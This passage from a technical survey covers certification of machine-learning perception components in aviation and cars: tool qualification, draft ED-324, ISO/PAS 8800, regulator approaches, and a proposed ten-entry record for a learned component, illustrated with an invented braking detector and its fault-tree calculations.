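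None of the four goes from a hazard to a limit on a learned component and then to a proof about that component. Vanderbilt University's ALC toolchain, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded through its Assured Autonomy programme, aims to cover more of these steps. It combines architecture models, training, verification tools and safety arguments for systems with learned components. Such a toolchain can automatically pass a requirement to a verifier, but it can't express "at most 3.3% misses in fog" as a verification query.

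### Tool qualification

A fault tree or proof from a toolchain is only as reliable as the programs that produced it. The aviation software standard DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) therefore requires engineers to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required task and nobody verifies its output. They do this by specifying what the tool must do in the project, testing that it does so and controlling which version people use, as detailed in the companion standard DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe).

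How much evidence a tool needs depends on the damage its errors could do. There are five tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, downwards:

| What the tool does | For level A software | For level C software |
|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the product, such as code | TQL-1 | TQL-3 |
| Checks the product and lets engineers omit other work | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
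| Checks the product, with no other work omitted | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A verifier needs a less demanding qualification level than a code generator because it can only fail to detect an error, whereas a code generator can introduce one into the aircraft's software.

The need to qualify translators between models is easy to overlook. Isabelle has a small kernel that checks each step of a proof, and Kausch and colleagues cite earlier work showing that engineers could qualify it for avionics. They add that the program translating SysML models into Isabelle's language would also need qualification. If the translator left out one transition of a state machine, Isabelle's proof would be valid, but it would apply to a different component from the one in the SysML model.

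Engineers can avoid qualifying a translator by checking what it produces. For the invented vehicle, the choices might look like this:

| Program | Possible mistake | Check on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree generator | Omits the shared power supply | Compare the cut sets with the wiring |
| Exporter to ONNX | Puts padding on the wrong side | Run both versions on the same images |
| Query generator | Swaps distance and speed | Try inputs with known answers |
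| Verifier | Reports a false proof | Check a certificate with a separate program |
| Program that returns results to the design model | Records a timeout as a proof | Feed in one result of each kind |

A simple check like this would have caught the problem with the rotor event in SAFT-GT. An engineer who translated a tree containing only that event would have seen a mean time to failure of 1.4 seconds and looked for the reason.

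People have to repeat their checks after every retraining, while a tool's qualification remains valid until the tool or its use changes. If developers retrain a detector every month, it makes sense to qualify the tools that run each time or to automate the checks. Nobody is likely to qualify a large training framework such as PyTorch, so the evidence has to come from verifying the trained network, which for images mostly means testing.

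Car makers follow a similar principle under ISO 26262. They assess whether an error in a tool could cause a safety requirement to be violated, and how likely the rest of the process is to catch that error. A tool needs no qualification if other steps would reliably catch its errors.

### ED-324 is still a draft

For the learned component itself, aviation's main answer will be ED-324, which has the American number ARP6983. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it together. Earlier sections described its W-shaped life cycle and its model description. The committee presented the scope of the draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in August 2025, in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first issue is narrow:

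- It covers models trained beforehand on labelled examples, and excludes those that go on learning in service.
- It applies up to level C, so a failure may have Major or Minor effects but not Hazardous or Catastrophic ones.
- It leaves out information security and human factors.

Pai's alert for No Entry signs would qualify, since a missing alert counts as a minor failure condition, but a detector whose misses could kill people, like the one in the invented vehicle, would not. Aviation's guidelines for whole systems allow a lower assurance level for one of several independent components, so a learned detector might still support a conventional one in a more critical function. The engineers would then have to show that the two are independent, which fog would again make difficult.

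The draft treats the models and the data processing they need as one unit, the "machine learning constituent". Changing how the inputs are scaled therefore counts as changing the constituent, even if the network's weights stay the same.

The committee treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance against thresholds and accepted errors. It also holds that a deployed model is software, so it is either correct or incorrect. Together, these positions imply that a detector with a 3% miss rate is correct if its requirement allows 3.3%. On this view, only the supporting hardware fails at random. A certifier who agrees may object to a fault tree like Pai's, but the safety engineer still has to count the permitted misses somewhere.

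After the first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared in June 2026, still lists ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's target dates are December 2026 for separate reports on human factors and information security, and June 2027 for a report with supporting information. Applicants will therefore have to work without some of the explanations for a while after the standard is published.

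### European and American regulators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards requirements for each domain of aviation. Its first, general proposal dates from November 2025, and as of September 2026 it had not yet published its responses to the comments.

The FAA has put more emphasis on fitting AI into existing rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance recommends working within the established aviation system, starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards. It has also paid for research into other ways of arguing that a system is safe. For example, Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE developed an approach for the FAA based on Overarching Properties. Instead of showing that they followed a prescribed process, applicants argue that the system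 has three properties. For the invented detector, the argument would have to establish the following:

| Property | What the engineers must show |
|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements, including the limit of 3.3% misses in fog, capture what the vehicle needs |
| Correctness | The detector meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions |
| Innocuity | Anything else the detector does is harmless |

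Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network. Engineers can check ordinary software for code that no requirement calls for, but they can't check a network's weights this way. The approach gives applicants more freedom in choosing evidence and gives the certifier more to judge. It is research for the FAA and not FAA policy.

The two regulators may differ little in practice, because both can refer to ED-324 once it exists. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. These companies sell on both sides of the Atlantic, so they have an interest in similar requirements. The paper identifies perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, so manufacturers want learned components in the conditions where evidence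 is hardest to collect.

Neither regulator has a settled method yet, and Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both as still developing guidance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran until 2024, also notes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

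### Road vehicles and ISO/PAS 8800

Car makers already have ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement among its members than a full standard. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers insufficient performance, and adapts both to components that use AI.

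The makers of the hypothetical vehicle would have to derive safety requirements for the detector from the vehicle's hazards and show that the training and test data suit them. They would also analyse how the detector's errors could cause harm, verify the detector, and monitor it after sale. An assurance argument would connect this evidence to the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification also asks for confidence in the frameworks and tools used to develop the model, so the exporter and the training software need some justification here too.

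Unlike ED-324, ISO/PAS 8800 does not exclude components whose failure could kill. It also sets no general limit on misses, so the 3.3% figure would have to come from the makers' own safety analysis. An assessor would want to see how they derived it, including the share of encounters that happen in fog and the radar's failure rate in fog.

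## What should a standard model of a learned component contain?

The makers of the invented vehicle would have to search a SysML model, an ONNX file and several test reports, and ask the people who worked on the detector, to answer an assessor's questions about the 3.3% limit. A standard record could hold the answers in one place. No published standard includes everything that the record's users would need, so the ten entries below are a synthesis. Each entry is included because someone in the braking example would make a mistake without it.

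| User | Task | Entries needed |
|---|---|---|
| System architect | Connect the detector to the camera and the controller | 1. Typed interface with physical units |
| Implementer | Build the program for the vehicle's processor | 2. Reference to the exact network and its semantics; 7. Numerical tolerance |
| Safety engineer | Calculate the fault tree | 3. Operating conditions; 4. Assumptions and guarantees; 5. Error rates by condition, with confidence intervals and dependence on other components |
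| Designer of the brake controller | Decide what to do when the detector is unsure | 6. Uncertainty outputs and monitors |
| Machine-learning engineer | Retrain the network | 8. Origin of the training and test data |
| Certifier | Decide what to believe, and for how long | 9. Evidence, with the tool and version that produced it; 10. Rules for what lapses after retraining |

### Why each entry is there

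If the interface states units, a program can detect that a supplier has swapped the distance and speed columns. The interface also marks where the component ends. Pai counts the hardware, the software and any processing before and after the model as part of the component, and the record should include them too. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) supports this. Its minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, an inventory of a system's parts and their origins, give input preprocessing as an example of what to record about a model.

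The G7 list also includes a hash of the network, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters a single weight. A hash identifies the file but does not specify the exact arithmetic, so the implementer also needs a reference program, such as the one proposed in connection with SONNX, and a tolerance, which the G7 list does not include.

For conditions and contracts, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes interface specifications with much the same contents. The assumptions can cover sensor quality, the environment, delays and changes in the input distribution. The expected properties cover the permitted outputs, their consistency over time and the response time. The proposal treats these specifications as documentation that guides tests and monitors, not as guarantees by themselves.

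There are arguments for and against including an entry for error rates. *CUBICS* (2026) describes contracts in which the guarantee depends on the current situation, so a detector would have one guarantee for fog and another for clear weather. It expresses them in subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. In the usual form of this logic, n encounters without a miss leave an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2), which is 17% after 10 encounters and 0.2% after 1,000. Aviation guidelines, however, avoid failure probabilities for software. An aviation supplier might accept the same figures if they were labelled as performance measurements.

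*CUBICS* helps less with dependence. Each component keeps its own guarantees and passes them to the next component as evidence for that component's assumptions, which avoids a fragile statistical model of the whole system. This works for a chain such as camera, detector and controller, but not for the detector and the radar, which have to be tested together because they back each other up.

A detector also needs a way to signal that its result may be unreliable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends an explicit "unknown" or "degraded" output, with its confidence and origin, whenever an assumption fails or the uncertainty is too high. SESAME's *Safety Analysis Concept and Methodology for EDDI development* (2021) covers the related uncertainty wrapper, which encloses a learned model and adds an uncertainty estimate to its outputs. The record must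 also give the rate of "unknown" outputs, because a supplier could otherwise reduce the miss rate to zero by having the detector output "unknown" for every image.

Under the G7 list, a dataset's description should include its origin, collection method, processing and labelling steps, and the method that produced any synthetic data. The list suggests one hash for the whole dataset file, which is enough to recognise the dataset, but a hash for each image would also let a program find test images in the training set. Successive video images of the same pedestrian would still have different hashes, so the training and test data should come from separate drives.

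The G7 list includes the name and version of the tool that produced the bill of materials, but a certifier also needs the name and version of the tool behind each test or proof. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) notes that two reports from a joint project by the company Daedalean and EASA left changes after certification, such as retraining, for later work. In most cases, it would be enough for each piece of evidence to list everything it depends on, such as the network's hash, the test data and the tool version, and to lapse when anything on that list changes or, if it has no list, when anything changes at all.

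### A record for the braking detector

The makers have now improved the detector until it meets its limit in fog. All the contents of this record are invented:

| Entry | Detector, version 7 |
|---|---|
| 1. Interface | Input: colour image of 640 × 480 pixels, 20 per second, each value divided by 255. Output: "obstacle", "none" or "unknown"; distance in metres; time of the image in milliseconds |
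| 2. Network | ONNX file with hash and operator-set version; 32-bit floating point; reference program for the order of operations; confidence threshold of 0.4 |
| 3. Conditions | Day and night, up to 15 metres per second, visibility of at least 50 metres. "Fog" means visibility below 1,000 metres and "clear" means the rest |
| 4. Contract | Assumes fog in at most 5% of encounters, radar failures in at most 1% of foggy and 0.05% of clear encounters, and independence within each. Guarantees at most 3.3% misses in fog and 0.5% in clear weather, and a message within 0.3 seconds |
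| 5. Error rates, with 95% confidence intervals | Fog: 280 misses in 10,000 encounters, or 2.8% (2.5% to 3.1%). Clear: 80 in 20,000, or 0.4% (0.3% to 0.5%). Fog with a failed radar: 3 in 100, or 3% (1% to 8.5%) |
| 6. Monitor | Answers "unknown" when the image is unlike the training data, in 0.5% of foggy encounters; the rates above count these as misses |
| 7. Tolerance | Edges of predicted boxes within 0.5 pixels of the trained network's on 100,000 images |
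| 8. Data | 400,000 training images and 30,000 test encounters from different roads, with labelling rules and a hash for each image |
| 9. Evidence | Test report with date, tester and version of the test program; robustness proofs for 500 images, with the verifier's version, number type and queries |
| 10. Lapse | A list of dependencies for each test and proof |

The safety engineer can calculate the vehicle's total failure rate directly from the record. It is 1.69 failures per 100,000 encounters, or 1.89 if both miss rates are at the upper ends of their intervals, so the vehicle meets its target of 2.

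But the third error rate shows how much this result depends on independence. The radar failed in only 100 of the foggy tests. Three misses in those 100 tests are consistent with the 2.8% expected if the channels fail independently, but also with a true rate of 8.5%, which would raise the total to 4.5. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.5 percentage points would take roughly 4,000 foggy encounters with a failed radar. A certifier who saw only the first two rates would miss this weakness. With the third, the certifier can ask for those tests or for a physical reason why the two channels should fail independently.

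### After retraining on night scenes

The team then adds night scenes to the training data and produces version 8. In the same tests, the new network misses only 0.2% of obstacles in clear weather, but 3.8% in fog. Most of the record needs attention:

| Entry | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Interface | Carries over once a program has confirmed the same types, units and scaling |
| Network | Gets a new hash |
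| Conditions and assumptions | Carry over, because they concern the weather, the radar and the road |
| Guarantees | The safety engineer compares them with the new rates |
| Error rates | The testers measure all three again |
| Monitor | The team rebuilds it, because the new network has different internal features |
| Tolerance | The implementer compares the new program with the new network |
| Data | The team adds the night images and checks that none is in the test set |
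| Evidence | Tests and proofs of version 7 lapse; the qualification of the tools remains valid |

The testers can run the new network on their recordings from the old tests, including the 100 encounters with a failed radar, instead of driving the routes again. They can't reuse the recordings indefinitely, because if the team keeps choosing the network that scores best on them, the score will increasingly overstate the network's performance.

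In the fault tree, only the cut set in which the detector and the radar both fail changes:

| | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 0.52% | 0.38% |
| Detector and radar both fail in fog, per 100,000 encounters | 1.40 | 1.90 |
| Detector and radar both fail in clear weather | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Controller fails, or camera hardware and radar both fail | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.69 | 2.10 |

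Version 8 misses about a quarter fewer obstacles overall, so a carmaker who saw only the average miss rate would install the update, even though the vehicle would then no longer meet its target.

The contract also fails, because 3.8% exceeds the guaranteed 3.3%. Fewer misses in clear weather allow more misses in fog, so the safety engineer can recalculate the limit, but it rises only to 3.6%. The makers can keep version 7, retrain with more examples of fog, or sell version 8 only where at most 4.7% of encounters are foggy.

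### Machine-readable operating conditions

The entry for operating conditions can build on ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023), which specifies a hierarchy of terms for the conditions in which an automated vehicle may drive and a format for using them to define an operational design domain. The standard does not cover how to test these conditions or monitor them during a drive. The British standards body BSI (2025) has published a guide to the standard with further examples.

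OpenODD, which ASAM (2025) released in April 2025, makes such definitions readable by programs. ASAM is an association that develops standards for the car industry. OpenODD has one data model and several file formats, including spreadsheets and YAML, a simple text format. Engineers write rules that include or exclude conditions. In simplified form, and not in the standard's exact syntax, the detector's rules might be:

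```
include:
  speed: 0 to 15 m/s
  time_of_day: [day, night]
exclude:
  visibility: below 50 m
```

An earlier ASAM concept paper requires the format to be measurable and verifiable, so "visibility below 50 metres" is suitable but "dense fog" is not. A program can check whether two rules contradict each other or whether a test drive stayed inside the domain. OpenODD also has a term for the current conditions, which a vehicle with a visibility sensor could compare with the permitted ones.

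The term "operational design domain" needs care when aviation and car suppliers exchange records. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, attributes numerous misunderstandings to ambiguous definitions and proposes formal ones. According to *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, ISO applies the term to the whole system, while EASA applies it only to the part that contains the learned model. That part's domain can be wider than the whole system's. For example, a team might train the braking detector for visibility down to 30 metres, although the vehicle's domain ends at 50, so that the detector works reliably near the vehicle's limit. The record should therefore state whether its conditions are for the whole system or for the part that contains the learned model.

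### Model cards and bills of materials

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended use, limitations and test results. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* compares formats and shows that the template from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, recommends separate results for different conditions and groups. This recommendation supports the entry for error rates by condition. But most model cards are ordinary text, so a fault tree program can't read them.

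*Responsible AI @ ONNX*, by Cheruvu, Esteves and colleagues at Intel (2022), proposes storing the model card's contents inside the ONNX file as structured data. A runtime could then query this data before executing the network and, if the user wishes, reject a network that lacks it. A vehicle could use the same mechanism to reject a detector whose supporting evidence is no longer valid.

Bills of materials bring similar information into software supply chains. The two main formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. SPDX 3.0 has 15 fields specific to AI, including the model's type, limitations and metrics. Another field, which the Hugging Face template lacks, records the decision threshold for each metric. The detector's record needs this threshold, because raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 would cause more misses without changing the network.

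All 15 fields are optional, however. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* add only that each AI package must have one declared and one concluded licence, so a supplier can conform without giving any error rates. The categories in SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* come from a general European method for assessing consumer products and other goods, so they can't replace a hazard analysis. In January 2026, SPDX (2026) released a version 3.1 candidate for testing. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, lists a new safety profile and updated profiles for AI and datasets.

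CycloneDX comes closer to what the safety engineer needs. In OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026), a performance metric can have a value, a confidence interval and a "slice", which names the part of the test data the metric applies to. The makers could enter one metric for fog and another for clear weather. They could also describe each compressed version of a network as a separate component, so that nobody confuses its test results with the original's. But the operational design domain belongs under "use cases", which are free text, and a metric has no field for recording dependence on another component.

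The next table compares these formats with the standards from earlier sections. "Full" means a standard has dedicated elements for the entry. "Partial" means it covers some of the entry or has a general element that engineers can adapt. Comment fields do not count towards the ratings because they could hold anything.

| Entry | SysML v2 | Digital Dependability Identity | ONNX | VNN-LIB 2.0 | OpenODD | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
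|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interface with units | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| 2. Exact network and semantics | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Operating conditions | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial |
| 4. Assumptions and guarantees | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
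| 5. Error rates and dependence | Partial | Partial | None | None | None | Partial | Partial |
| 6. Uncertainty outputs and monitors | Partial | Partial | None | None | None | None | None |
| 7. Numerical tolerance | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| 8. Origin of the data | Partial | Partial | None | None | None | Full | Full |
| 9. Evidence with tool and version | Partial | Partial | None | None | None | Partial | Partial |
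| 10. Rules for lapsing | Partial | Partial | None | None | None | None | None |

Six of the ten entries are not fully covered anywhere. A small SysML v2 library could define them without a new file format, and could link to an OpenODD file for the operating conditions and a bill of materials for the data.

### Is it too early for a standard?

Standards committees usually write down what practitioners already do, and there is little common practice for learned components. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) surveys 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Requirements on the interfaces of sensors, perception and neural networks were comparatively rare, even where they matter most, and researchers seldom stated their assumptions probabilistically. A committee that standardized the fields for dependence today might choose the wrong ones,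 and companies would have to fill them in for years.

Starting early both hurt and helped VNN-LIB. Verifiers accepted incompatible variants of its first version, but years of use revealed what the second version needed. A committee could reduce the risk of starting early by standardising only the fields that few people dispute, such as the interface, the hash, the conditions and the origin of the data, and publishing the fields for dependence and monitors as experimental. The G7 agencies have taken a similar approach, with a voluntary list that they expect to refine.

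### What suppliers would have to reveal

A supplier may not want competitors to know that its detector is weak in fog, or where its training images come from. A hash of the network or dataset reveals neither, but the carmaker can use it to confirm that a test report is about the delivered version. An independent assessor could inspect the data and sign a statement about it.

The error rates are harder to keep secret, because the carmaker can't calculate a total without them. The carmaker could measure them itself, using a copy of the detector that it can run but not inspect. It could measure the entry for dependence the same way, since it may be the only one with recordings in which its radar failed. Alternatively, the safety engineer could assume the worst about every missing entry. If the supplier gives no rate for fog, the engineer enters 100%, and the total rises to about 50 in 100,000.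 The carmaker then has to exclude fog or choose another supplier, so the first supplier has a reason to disclose the rate.

### A tidy record can be wrong

People may trust a number more when it appears in a well-organised file, even if the number is wrong. An example in the CycloneDX guide gives the language model Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on a test of about 14,000 questions, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. Whoever wrote the example seems to have centred the interval on the confidence level, 95%, instead of on the score. The standard formula gives an interval from about 57.4 to 59.0. A check of the file's format would not catch the error, because all the fields have the right names and types.

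A program could catch this mistake by checking that each value is inside its interval. It could also recalculate the 2.8% from the 280 misses and 10,000 encounters, which is a good reason to record the counts. Such checks cannot establish that the foggy test images resemble real fog, so the certifier also needs the evidence for that claim and the name of whoever vouches for it. OWASP CycloneDX plans to include both in version 2.0, announced for autumn 2026. Each claim would include the technique, tool, confidence, location of the evidence, time and author. If someone pays for an auditor, the auditor's conclusion could be recorded beside a supplier's contradictory one, which would make the disagreement visible.

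### Components that learn in operation

A record of this kind can't usefully describe a detector that keeps learning while the vehicle drives, because each update changes the detector's hash and invalidates its evidence. If 10,000 vehicles each learn from their own journeys, they soon contain 10,000 different detectors, and each would need its own 30,000 test encounters.

The makers can avoid the problem by collecting data from all the vehicles, training one new version and testing it before anyone installs it. The vehicles then improve in steps rather than continuously. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* proposes a similar loop for aircraft, in which information from operation leads to a new evaluation of the learned component. If a component must learn on the road, the guarantee has to come from something that doesn't learn, such as the lidar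 safety layer described earlier. The learned component's record then needs to show only that the component can't interfere with that layer.

### Large generative models

The list assumes that engineers can state a component's task and operating conditions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult for generative models. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, its behaviour varies with the wording of the request, and its provider may update it without telling the companies that use it. Lee and colleagues propose safety cases that link each claim to current measurements, with reusable patterns for handling updates.

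A general-purpose model can still have a narrow task as a component if the makers restrict how they use it. Suppose they replace the detector with a large model that can describe any image, but always give it the same written instruction and accept only "obstacle", "none" or "unknown" as an answer. The testers can still measure its misses in fog as before. The record also needs the instruction, the settings that control random variation in the answers, and the exact version of the model. If the same image can produce different answers, the testers also have to run each encounter several times. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* supports this kind of restriction, with structured descriptions of the world and explicit assumptions at each interface, but it is a research agenda and not a tested method.

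The restriction fails if the provider can change the model remotely, because the makers then have no fixed version to test unless they have their own copy. It also fails if passengers can give the model instructions in their own words, since nobody can list those inputs or say how often each will occur. For software agents, which choose their own actions, CycloneDX 2.0 is to record the behaviour developers permit and the behaviour others have observed. This record would help investigators find an agent that exceeded its permissions, but it would not give a safety engineer a failure rate. In the braking vehicle, ordinary software would therefore have to prevent the model from releasing the brakes, whatever a passenger asked for.
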